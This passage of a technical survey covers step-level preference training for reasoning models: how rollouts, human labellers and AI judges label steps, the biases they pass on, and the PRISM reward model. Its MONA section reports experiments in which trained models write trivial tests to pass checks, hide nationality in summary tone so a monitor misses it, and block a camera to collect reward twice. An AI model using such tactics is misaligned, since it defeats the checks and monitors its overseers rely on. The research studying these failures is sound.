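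Using a weaker finisher also adds noise, even if the order of the steps stays the same. If it halves two steps' chances of success, from 0.5 and 0.7 to 0.25 and 0.35, eight rollouts put the steps in the wrong order about 24% of the time instead of 14%. Xiong and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged whether a prefix could still lead to a right answer about as accurately as an 8-billion-parameter one. That test uses hard estimation, which is easier than ranking two promising steps. They also measured how well the selected pairs agreed with a reference based on 16 rollouts, which is itself noisy. For the two hardest benchmarks, AIME 2024 and GPQA, they used the base model to finish the solutions instead of a weaker model.

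An experiment with Llama-3.1-8B separates the effect of the pairs from the effect of the planner. The figures are average accuracy in percent on MATH500 (500 problems from MATH), AIME 2024, GPQA and a test of logical reasoning.

| System | Whole-answer DPO | Step-level DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One policy | 51.6 | 59.1 |
| Planner and executor | 55.3 | 66.1 |

Step-level pairs raised the average by 7.5 points for the single policy and 10.8 points for the two-level system. With one policy, they also beat whole-answer pairs by 5.8 points on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 6.9 points on a 7-billion-parameter one. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct final answers, averaged 60.0% with the single Llama policy, close to step-level DPO, but its training solutions were limited to 4,096 tokens, half the limit for step-level DPO.

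Xiong and colleagues used the same number of problems and updates for step-level and whole-answer DPO, but labelling the steps took far more sampling. With four steps per problem, two candidates per step and eight rollouts per candidate, each problem required 64 rollouts, or about 190,000 tokens if each rollout has 3,000. Whole-answer DPO needed only four complete solutions per problem. Part of step-level DPO's lead may therefore come from the extra computation.

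The paper also describes its training inconsistently. The main text gives two candidates per step, batches of 32 and four passes over the data, but the appendix gives four candidates, batches of 256 and one pass per round. The printed algorithm starts each round with no pairs, while the appendix describes keeping earlier pairs in a store of up to 50,000, so it is unclear how much of the training used current data.

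## Can people and AI judges compare single steps?

Rollouts rank two steps by what happens after them. A human or language-model judge usually sees only the problem, the prefix and the candidate steps. This is enough to check whether a step is valid, but the judge has to predict whether it will help solve the problem. Published instructions differ in how much they ask judges to predict.

### How people labelled PRM800K

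*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI collected PRM800K. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems, and hired labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. Under the instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any computation in it is easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress. Every other step is negative, including a correct one that takes too large a leap to check. Labellers saw the correct final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one route.

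In the first phase, labellers rated several candidate steps after the same prefix. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or a neutral one if none were positive. If every candidate was negative, labellers could write a step themselves. These ratings could be used to build step-level pairs, but the procedure was slow. The candidates were often repetitive, and some solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that barely advanced. The phase produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

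For the rest, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers read each one from the top and stopped at the first step they marked negative. Most of these solutions were chosen because they had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. The filtered dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Stopping at the first error keeps the work close to that of grading a whole solution, because a grader without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway. Labellers also don't have to decide how to rate a valid deduction from a false line. But a single solution supplies only one step per prefix. Steps that share a prefix come mainly from the first phase, and even there a pair needs two candidates with different labels. Labellers also didn't choose between steps directly, so PRM800K is good evidence that people can rate steps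 but much weaker evidence that they can rank two acceptable ones.

The ratings were still useful. For each of 234 recent exam questions in science and mathematics, Lightman and colleagues used reward models to pick one of 100 sampled solutions. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a model trained on final answers. The two models had different training sets, but step labels also gave better results in smaller experiments that used identical solutions, with the large reward model replacing the human labellers.

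### Feedback on the process and on the outcome

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind instead asked annotators to mark the first "major mistake" in solutions to GSM8K problems, using a reference solution for comparison. A major mistake was a step that contained incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. A true statement can therefore be a major mistake if it commits the solution to a dead end. Annotators can probably spot a dead end in grade-school arithmetic when they have a reference solution, but this is much harder for an open problem.

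The table shows the percentage of final answers that are wrong and the percentage of right answers reached through at least one faulty step.

| Training and selection | Wrong answer | Faulty step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitation of human solutions, majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitation, selection by a reward model trained on final answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
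| Imitation, selection by a reward model trained on step labels | 14.1 | 3.5 |

Feedback on outcomes produced nearly as many right answers as imitation, but more of them came from faulty reasoning. In one such solution, the model wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the correct total of 12.

Surprisingly, the predictions of the reward model trained only on final answers agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with the model's own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that the result may not carry over to other fields, because in mathematics faulty reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

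Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed the entrance test, and the researchers later dropped the ratings of four more. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. The researchers call this figure slightly inflated because they had used the same problems to filter the annotators.

Raters agreed less about solutions with correct answers. For the model in the first row, both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of these solutions and at least one did in 31.7%, so they disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. For the system with the fewest errors, at least one rater found a mistake in 6.8% of the solutions, but the two never found one in the same solution. People seem to agree fairly well on where a failed solution goes wrong, but less well on whether a solution with a correct answer contains a mistake.

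### What a fragment reveals

A judge who accepts the prefix has only the few lines of a single step to check. Comparing two candidates side by side is easier because the judge can look at where they differ, such as 30 versus 3 in the congruence problem.

Oi and colleagues take the opposite view in their introduction, calling it unrealistic to ask users to judge pieces of an unfinished answer. They don't test the claim, and their only example is a single token. They are surely right about tokens, as Phi-4's choice between "the" and "that" illustrates. But PRM800K is a large counterexample for lines of mathematics, at least when people are judging whether a line is correct.

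The objection is stronger when the judge has to say how *useful* a step is. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a system that answers questions by alternating between reasoning and searching for documents, using step labels from the language model QwQ-32B. The researchers labelled 50 of the system's runs by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. They also compared QwQ-32B's labels with a stronger model's, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether a passage added useful information. Only a tenth of the audited steps were reasoning steps, so the last figure is imprecise, but it is far below the other two.

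One solution is to make the judge's task easier. *VersaPRM* (2025) accepts a correct step that takes a logical approach, even if the approach later fails, and gives a correct but redundant step a middle grade. However, these criteria give a promising approach the same grade as a sensible one that will fail. They also mark a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort, so a model trained on such labels would learn to write steps that are easy to check as well as true.

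### How well AI judges find the first error

The standard test is *ProcessBench* (2024), in which a model reads a solution and either identifies the earliest wrong step or marks every step correct. Errors include bad arithmetic, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a judge that approves everything scores zero. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, the test has 3,400 cases, and in the original results the best open model was competitive with GPT-4o but worse than o1-mini.

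*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to ProcessBench, built from 80 recent olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 of those solutions. The table gives the same kind of score as for ProcessBench, once for finding the first error and once for grading every step.

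| Judge | First error | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 85.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4 | 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.5 | 18.4 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a dedicated step-level reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. It is still a strong baseline there and had the best overall result of the models compared in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), where a reward model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low.

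Weak judges fail by approving nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues report both the harmonic mean and the plain average of the two accuracies, which together determine both accuracies. By this calculation, Llama-3.3-70B accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. Such a judge would produce few pairs, because it would rarely give two siblings different labels.

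Stronger judges have appeared since October 2025, but the more recent evidence concerns whole proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, almost always because it was too strict. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 approved 7 of 48 proofs that all had critical errors, even though a much weaker model had written them. False approvals do the most damage when sound proofs are rare. If only one proof in ten were sound, more than half of the proofs approved by a judge with that error rate would be wrong, even if it approved every sound one.

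Choosing between two siblings should be easier than any of these tasks, because the judge is given the step to examine and an alternative to compare it with. But neither ProcessBench nor Hard2Verify tests this, so their scores are only an indirect guide to the quality of AI-labelled pairs.

### Biases that cancel in a pair and biases that don't

Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, had GPT-5-mini grade 594,690 steps from PRM800K. GPT-5-mini called 83.1% of the steps sound, while the human labellers called 91.3% sound. The researchers counted neutral steps as unsound, and counting them as sound would have widened the gap. In a held-out sample, GPT-5-mini under-rated computations by 14.6 percentage points and verification steps by 11.9. It also graded more strictly towards the end of a solution in that sample.

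When Murugaboopathy and colleagues told the model about these biases and had it grade again, the overall gap fell from 7.8 points to 0.9. The feedback shifted the model's threshold for calling a step sound but did not improve its ability to tell sound steps from unsound ones.

Some of these biases matter less when judges compare pairs. General strictness affects both siblings equally, and so does strictness about late steps, because siblings come at the same point in the solution. But a bias against one type of step can still skew the comparison. If one candidate calculates and the other restates the problem, a judge that is too hard on calculations will tend to favour the restatement.

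Order and length are also known to bias judgements of whole answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the answer in the top position by 4.7% and that AI judges preferred longer answers more strongly than people did. For steps, a trainer can deal with order bias by asking the judge twice, with the candidates swapped the second time, and dropping pairs whose verdict changes, or by having each step rated separately. Length bias is harder to correct for, since a step may be longer because it shows its working.

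The remaining bias is a judge's preference for its own writing. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that this bias is hard to measure, since a model may prefer its own text because the text is better. The bias should do little harm when one model writes both siblings and another judges them, as in most of Step-DPO's data. The risk is greater when the judge also writes the preferred step.

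### Approval as a limit on what a model learns

Apart from accuracy, another reason to judge steps is that a model rewarded only for steps an overseer approves in advance has less reason to develop plans the overseer would not understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) build a training method on this idea in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step $a_i$ with everything that follows from it. Leaving out discounting, it maximises

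$$r(h_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} r(h_j,a_j)\Big],$$

whereas MONA maximises only

$$r^{I}(h_i,a_i) + r^{A}(h_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The model can still learn long plans, but the foresight has to come from the overseer. This removes the incentive for *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the model earns a high reward in an undesired way through two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone.

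Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three small environments, giving ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards in each.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. Another language model graded the tests for correctness but not for coverage. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its code passed without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it scored low on hidden tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but a higher score on the hidden tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told Gemini to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

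In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality, and accuracy was about the best possible without it. More generally, training a model on judgements of its written reasoning may make that reasoning less informative, because the model can learn to write what the judge approves of and leave out what determines its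 answer.

The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this. Agents that optimised over many moves learned to obstruct the camera with one block and collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the MONA agent needed a somewhat longer planning horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the hack.

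Almost by definition, MONA earns less of the measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, and it also misses good strategies that no overseer would foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts first took for a blunder. They think the method is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intend it for much more capable ones. Lightman and colleagues found no such trade-off in mathematics, where step labels improved accuracy, but their labellers could understand the good solutions.

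Step-level preference training resembles MONA when a judge labels each step without seeing where it leads, because the loss at each step then depends only on the judge's verdict on that step. The resemblance ends when the labels come from rollouts. In the loan task, when the researchers replaced the overseer's approval with the results of rollouts by a frozen copy of the model, the hidden use of nationality returned. Step-DPO is in between, because its pairs depend on both a judge's verdict and the final answer.

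Approval does not protect against a trick that the model can carry out in a single step. In the programming task, the model could hard-code the expected outputs. It also has an incentive to make a bad step look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

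## What biases do the labels pass on to the trained models?

Random labelling errors, such as those from using too few rollouts, partly cancel out over a large dataset. Errors from a procedure that consistently favours the same kind of faulty step don't cancel out, and training on more data strengthens the model's preference for that kind of step.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Checking the final answer can't reveal a mistake that leaves the answer unchanged. Researchers call a solution with a right answer and faulty reasoning a *false positive*. The builders of *ProcessBench* had mathematicians check 1,700 right-answer solutions, written by twelve open models:

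| Source of problems | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

The rate rose with difficulty for every model, and no model was much worse than the others. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reported the same trend within MATH from an early hand check, where the rate was 8% overall and 30% at the hardest level.

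Such rates depend on what counts as a fault. ProcessBench counts missing justifications as faults, whereas Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, let annotators ignore small slips that didn't affect the answer. The AI judge in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) was told to count every skipped step as a fault.

Single-step pairs are less exposed to this problem than whole-answer pairs. Omni-MATH solutions have about eight steps, and 52% of those with right answers contain a wrong step. If each flawed solution contained just one, a step drawn at random from a right-answer solution would be wrong about 6% of the time. But a tree search favours any wrong step that reliably leads to a right answer, rather than drawing steps at random.

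More sampling doesn't remove the bias. Wang and colleagues compared automatic grading, which checks only the final answer, with human grading as they increased the number of samples. They tested two ways of choosing among complete solutions and two kinds of tree search. Accuracy generally rose under both kinds of grading, but the gap between the two remained. The researchers point out that training data built by search has the same weakness, because the programs that build it also check only the final answer.

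### Miracle steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined how faulty reasoning arrives at right answers. They studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, and sorted 131 faults in its reasoning into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. Another 21 were *miracle steps*, in which the correct result appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

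To find out where these results come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. They conclude that the model has probably memorised some answers. But there were only about 20 miracle steps, so the difference is roughly two standard errors. The model may also approximate some answers, since one list of candidates contains 807, 808, 809 and 810, and the right answer is 809.

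Memorised answers are especially harmful to rollout labels. If the model that completes the solution has memorised the answer, it can succeed after a good step or a bad one, so its success rate is a poor measure of the step's quality.

Stronger models also produce false positives, which are right answers that rest on faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems on which every right answer from the small model was a false positive. On these problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers were false positives, as were 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because of how they chose the problems, we can infer little from these rates about ordinary ones.

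One remedy is a reward model that grades the whole solution against a rubric written for the specific problem. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems had at least one sound, correct solution among 1,024 samples, compared with 26.7% after training with answer-only rewards. Miracle steps fell by 71%.

However, false positives remained common. When only the answer had to be right, the shares were 57.9% and 83.9%. About a quarter of the problems with at least one right answer still had no sound solution, down from just over half. The experiment graded complete solutions, so it supports checking the reasoning but doesn't test step-level pairs.

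### When the test has the same bias as the labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and a third on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. In the table, best-of-8 accuracy is the percentage of right answers when the reward model picks one of eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks. The last two columns give results on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench.

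| Source of labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score | First errors located | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 65.9 | 40.1 | 12.1 | 54.4 |
| AI judge | 65.3 | 46.5 | 22.3 | 95.4 |
| People | 64.9 | 56.5 | 29.8 | 86.3 |

The two tests rank the three kinds of label in opposite orders. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so a reward model gets full credit for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Accepting such reasoning lowers its score on ProcessBench. The best-of-8 differences are small, and a simple majority vote did better than all three models, at 66.2%. Even so, choosing labels by best-of-8 score alone would have meant picking the kind that was worst at finding errors.

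The rollout-trained model also rejected nearly half of the correct Omni-MATH solutions. A likely cause is that the finisher often fails on hard problems even after a correct step, so rollout labels can be too harsh as well as too generous.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on this subset did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Filtering reduced the amount of training data needed, but the judge alone could have produced most of the improvement in accuracy. Filtering also made labelling more work, because every solution needed both kinds of check.

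### Reward models that accept too many wrong steps

Even accurate step labels can produce a lenient reward model. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are labeled correct, but only 14.2% of its full solutions are correct. The share of correct steps was even higher in the sample that Murugaboopathy and colleagues used.

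This imbalance comes from how people grade solutions. If a labeller accepts three steps and stops at a mistake in the fourth, the solution is wrong but 75% of its labelled steps are correct. A classifier that can't tell good steps from bad would minimise its loss on such labels by giving every step a 75% chance of being correct. It would accept them all at the usual threshold of 50%.

Several reward models accept most wrong steps. On PRMBench, which tests how well models judge individual steps, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps but caught only 31% of the wrong ones. ReasonEval-7B caught 21%. GenPRM-7B doesn't show this bias. It caught 74% of the wrong steps but accepted only 52% of the correct ones.

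Agrawal and colleagues show what this leniency costs in best-of-$N$ selection, where a program generates $N$ answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Let $p$ be the share of generated answers that are correct and $a$ the reward model's *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose that it accepts every correct answer and that the program picks at random among the accepted ones. As $N$ grows, the chance of returning a correct answer approaches

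$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)a}.$$

Of 1,000 answers with $p = 0.3$, 300 are correct and 700 are wrong. If $a = 0.2$, the reward model accepts all the correct answers and 140 of the wrong ones, so a randomly chosen accepted answer is correct with probability $300/440 \approx 0.68$. Lowering $a$ to 0.1 leaves only 70 accepted wrong answers and raises the probability to about 0.81. Generating more answers doesn't raise it, because the numbers of correct and wrong accepted answers increase in the same proportion.

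They contrast this with false negatives, correct answers that the reward model rejects, which they say merely slow the search down. That is true if $a = 0$, when everything accepted is correct. But if the reward model also accepts some wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of the correct ones, their own formula for precision gives a ceiling of

$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}.$$

With $p = 0.3$, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, the ceiling falls from 0.81 to 0.75. Reducing false positives by rejecting more of everything can therefore undo part of the benefit.

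The formula also treats all accepted answers as equal, but most reward models give graded scores. When $N$ is very large, the result depends on which answers score highest. If one kind of wrong answer scores above every correct one, accuracy eventually falls to zero as $N$ grows, however low the average false-positive rate is.

### PRISM: the loss and the added data

Agrawal and colleagues propose PRISM to make reward models stricter. It replaces the usual correct/incorrect loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on step-level pairs. They built about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K's labels, then expanded the set to about 220,000 by *temporal lookahead*, which uses a later step from the same solution as the dispreferred continuation of an earlier prefix. Training starts with pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin and moves on to closer ones.

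The table shows error rates on PRMBench in percent. The number of pairs is what remained after filtering.

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as released | 69.3 | 4.3 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 7.1 |
| The same, from easy to hard | 60.6 | 7.2 |
| Correct/incorrect loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0 | 6.0 |
| PRISM: pairwise loss, 132,000 pairs, easy to hard | 47.1 | 12.7 |

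In a separate comparison on identical steps, switching from the correct/incorrect loss to the pairwise loss lowered the false-positive rate from 67.3% to 61.8%. But most of PRISM's improvement came with the added data. Under the pairwise loss, going from 12,000 to 132,000 pairs lowered the rate by a further 13.5 points. With the correct/incorrect loss, training on the large set lowered the released model's rate by only 2.3 points. The added pairs therefore seem to help mainly when combined with the pairwise loss.

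PRISM also rejects three times as many correct steps as the released model. The precision figures in the paper imply that about 86% of PRMBench's steps are correct. Out of 1,000 steps, the released model would accept 97 wrong ones and reject 37 correct ones, while PRISM would accept 66 wrong ones and reject 109 correct ones. PRISM would therefore make 175 mistakes in total, compared with 134 for the released model.

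The trade-off can still help when choosing among candidates, because the best achievable result depends on how much more often the reward model accepts correct items than wrong ones. That ratio rises from about 1.4 to 1.9. Agrawal and colleagues also varied the threshold for accepting a step and report that PRISM balances the two errors better than the released model, so the change isn't just the effect of a stricter threshold.

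Results on ProcessBench are less encouraging. After the third stage of training, the reward model found the first error in more of the flawed solutions but accepted fewer of the correct ones. Its combined score rose by 0.6 points on GSM8K, fell by 0.2 on MATH, and fell by 1.3 and 1.9 on the two hardest sets. The abstract nevertheless claims an improvement on both tests.

Used as a reward for reinforcement learning, PRISM raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K to 42.5%, compared with 31.2% for the released reward model. The difference is about 150 problems, far more than sampling error would explain, but it may not exceed the variation between training runs. PRISM gained 1.6 points on MATH-500 and did slightly worse on two other benchmarks.

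### Are the added negatives wrong?

Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a later step in a correct solution is usually true, but argue that it is an invalid continuation because it comes too early. Their example is writing the root of a quadratic equation before the intermediate simplifications.

It is reasonable to object to a step that depends on something not yet established. But a solver who goes straight from $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ to "$x = 2$ or $x = 3$" has made no mistake. If a pair ranks this line below a routine rearrangement, the reward model learns to prefer small steps, whether or not the larger step is sound. Lookahead can therefore replace one bias with another, and the rise in rejected correct steps is consistent with this.

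The breakdown of PRMBench scores is consistent with this. After the final training stage, the average score for simplicity, which covers redundant and circular steps, had risen from 52.1 to 59.7, while the average for soundness was still 71.0. PRISM seems to have learned more about ordering steps and avoiding unnecessary ones than about whether steps are valid. Having a judge identify and drop the lookahead steps that follow from the prefix would show how many of the negatives are really shortcuts.

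The filtering introduces another bias. Agrawal and colleagues discard every pair in which the reward model scores the dispreferred step above the preferred one, because they consider such pairs too difficult to learn from reliably. The discarded pairs include the wrong steps that the reward model overrates most, so training may leave out the step-level pairs that would correct the reward model's worst errors.

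### Reward models that read the formulas and ignore the words

A reward model can also learn to judge a step by only part of its content. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, tested this by dividing each step into a *thought*, which describes in words what to do, and a mathematical expression that carries it out. One copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the thoughts and another did the calculations. Tree search supplied the step-level pairs, and the researchers kept only those whose values differed by more than 0.7.

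They then trained four kinds of reward model on different parts of the text. Each reward model guided a search that sampled five candidates for the next step and kept the best. The table gives the percentage of problems solved for reward models built on two base models.

| What the reward model reads | DeepSeekMath: GSM8K | DeepSeekMath: MATH | Qwen2: GSM8K | Qwen2: MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 78.5 | 31.2 | 78.5 | 31.2 |
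| All thoughts and expressions | 86.2 | 38.6 | 82.9 | 35.6 |
| Expressions only | 85.8 | 39.6 | 83.8 | 35.1 |
| Newest expression only | 82.1 | 37.5 | 81.7 | 33.1 |
| Earlier steps and the next thought, without its expression | 79.4 | 31.0 | 81.7 | 31.4 |

Removing the words and keeping only the mathematical expressions made almost no difference. Over 20 runs, none of the four comparisons between full text and expressions alone was statistically significant, with $p$-values from 0.44 to 0.89. Removing the earlier expressions did lower accuracy, so the reward models rely on more than the newest expression. Still, the newest expression alone gave about half of the improvement on GSM8K and three quarters of the improvement on MATH for the DeepSeekMath version.

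Ma and colleagues conclude that these models can assess logical coherence in mathematical notation but struggle to do so in ordinary language. The last row supports this less than it appears to, because the label depends on what happened after the second model carried out the thought. If a sound plan was followed by a calculation error, the search could give the plan a low value, which no one could have predicted from the plan alone. The failure may therefore lie in the labels as well as in the reward model.

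The first model was also prompted to leave all calculations out of its thoughts. In that format, the expressions record most of what the plan accomplished, so removing the words loses little. Removing the words from a proof could lose much more, because they carry much of the argument.

The researchers suggest building reward models that read only the expressions. One such model, trained on data from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama from 48.5% to 54.1% on MATH. This shortens the input but makes the bias permanent, because the reward model can't detect a false reason beside a correct formula. The random-digit pairs of Lahlou and colleagues could encourage a similar bias in a policy, since the two steps in each pair differ only in their numbers.

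Length is another surface feature. Ma and colleagues noticed that their reward models favoured shorter solutions, although the search didn't reward brevity. They suspect that the search hadn't explored promising paths thoroughly enough, but leave the question open. It's also possible that a shorter path gives the model completing the solution fewer chances to make a mistake, in which case the labels correctly reflect that model's chance of success.

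A policy trained on step scores can exploit such preferences. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), a study of problems that include images, describes models that learned to write cautious analyses and short answers. They earned credit by carefully going through the given conditions, then made a wrong decision that led to a wrong answer.

### Problems and positions that yield no pairs

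A dataset can also be slanted when every label in it is correct. Most methods, including Step-DPO, get no pairs from problems that the model always or never solves. If the model solves a problem with probability $s$, the chance that $k$ independent attempts include at least one success and one failure is

$$1 - s^k - (1-s)^k.$$

If a model solves a problem with probability $s$, the chance that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% for $s = 0.5$, 57% for $s = 0.1$ or $0.9$, and 15% for $s = 0.02$ or $0.98$. The pairs therefore come mainly from problems that are moderately difficult for the model that generated the pairs.

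Zhao and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each problem in the dataset of Lai and colleagues and found that at least half were right for 75.6% of the problems. They call these problems easy, but a model can still learn from a problem it fails 40% of the time. They appear to have sampled the solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, which came out after the dataset, so the problems were probably harder for the models that produced the pairs.

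ISLA is meant to recover the problems that other methods lose. It starts with about 10,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B failed in all eight attempts and splits a worked solution to each into steps. The solution's next step becomes the preferred continuation, and whatever the model writes from the same prefix becomes the dispreferred one. ISLA then ranks the preferred steps by multiplying the rise in the model's success rate after the step by how unlikely the model was to write it.

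Training Qwen2.5-7B on all the steps raised its average accuracy on six benchmarks from 48.6% to 53.7%. Training on just the top-ranked steps, which contained 12% as many preferred tokens, raised it to 55.0%, while a random selection of the same size raised it to 52.0%. So unsolved problems can supply useful pairs, and it matters which steps a trainer keeps. But every version trained on the same hard problems, and without one trained on problems of ordinary difficulty, the experiment doesn't show that correcting the selection bias caused the gain.

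ISLA has its own labelling bias, because no one checks that the model's step is wrong. Many problems allow several good first moves, and the loss penalises all but the one in the worked solution. The ranking confirms that the preferred step helps, but not that it helps more than the model's own step, so it doesn't prevent this.

The labels also cover some positions in an answer more than others. In ProcessBench, a large share of first errors fall in the opening steps, partly because a later step can contain the first error only if every step before it is correct. If every step has a 10% chance of being wrong, the first error falls on step 1 in 10% of solutions and on step 8 in fewer than 5%. Methods that branch only at the first error, such as Step-DPO, therefore train mostly on early choices.

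Taking pairs from every step of a worked solution, as ISLA does before ranking, spreads them evenly across positions. It also varies the difficulty, since a hard problem becomes easier as the prefix supplies more of the solution. But the later prefixes consist of text that the model rarely writes itself, so training on them may not carry over to its own partial solutions.

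## How are step-level pairs used for agents that act over many turns?

For an agent, the prefix is the record of an interaction. If $q$ is the task, $a_i$ an action and $o_i$ the observation that came back from the environment, the prefix before action $t$ is

$$h_t = (q, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

An agent's prefix includes observations from a website, a database or a user, which the model didn't write. The step-level DPO loss can handle these because it treats the whole prefix as input, but making the pairs is harder. Feeding the same tokens back into a model is enough to resume a proof, but it doesn't empty a shopping basket or restore a deleted file. To find out where another action would have led, a trainer has to restore the environment as well as the text, or find another run that reached the same state.

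The environment may also respond differently each time. If $h'$ is the prefix after the next observation, the formula for the optimal policy becomes

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)} = r(h,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(h')\big] - V^*(h).$$

When we sum this over a run, the intermediate values no longer cancel completely. Each turn leaves a remainder $V^*(h') - \mathbb{E}[V^*(h')]$, which measures how lucky the observation was, so comparing whole runs credits the agent for that luck. A single-action pair ends before the next observation, so the loss keeps its form. But if the label comes from one completed run, luck can still determine which action is preferred.

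Finally, an agent can't always undo an action such as sending an email or making a payment. This makes exploration dangerous, and Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, advises training such agents only on logs or in a sandbox, a copy of the site where actions have no real consequences.

### Verified critical steps

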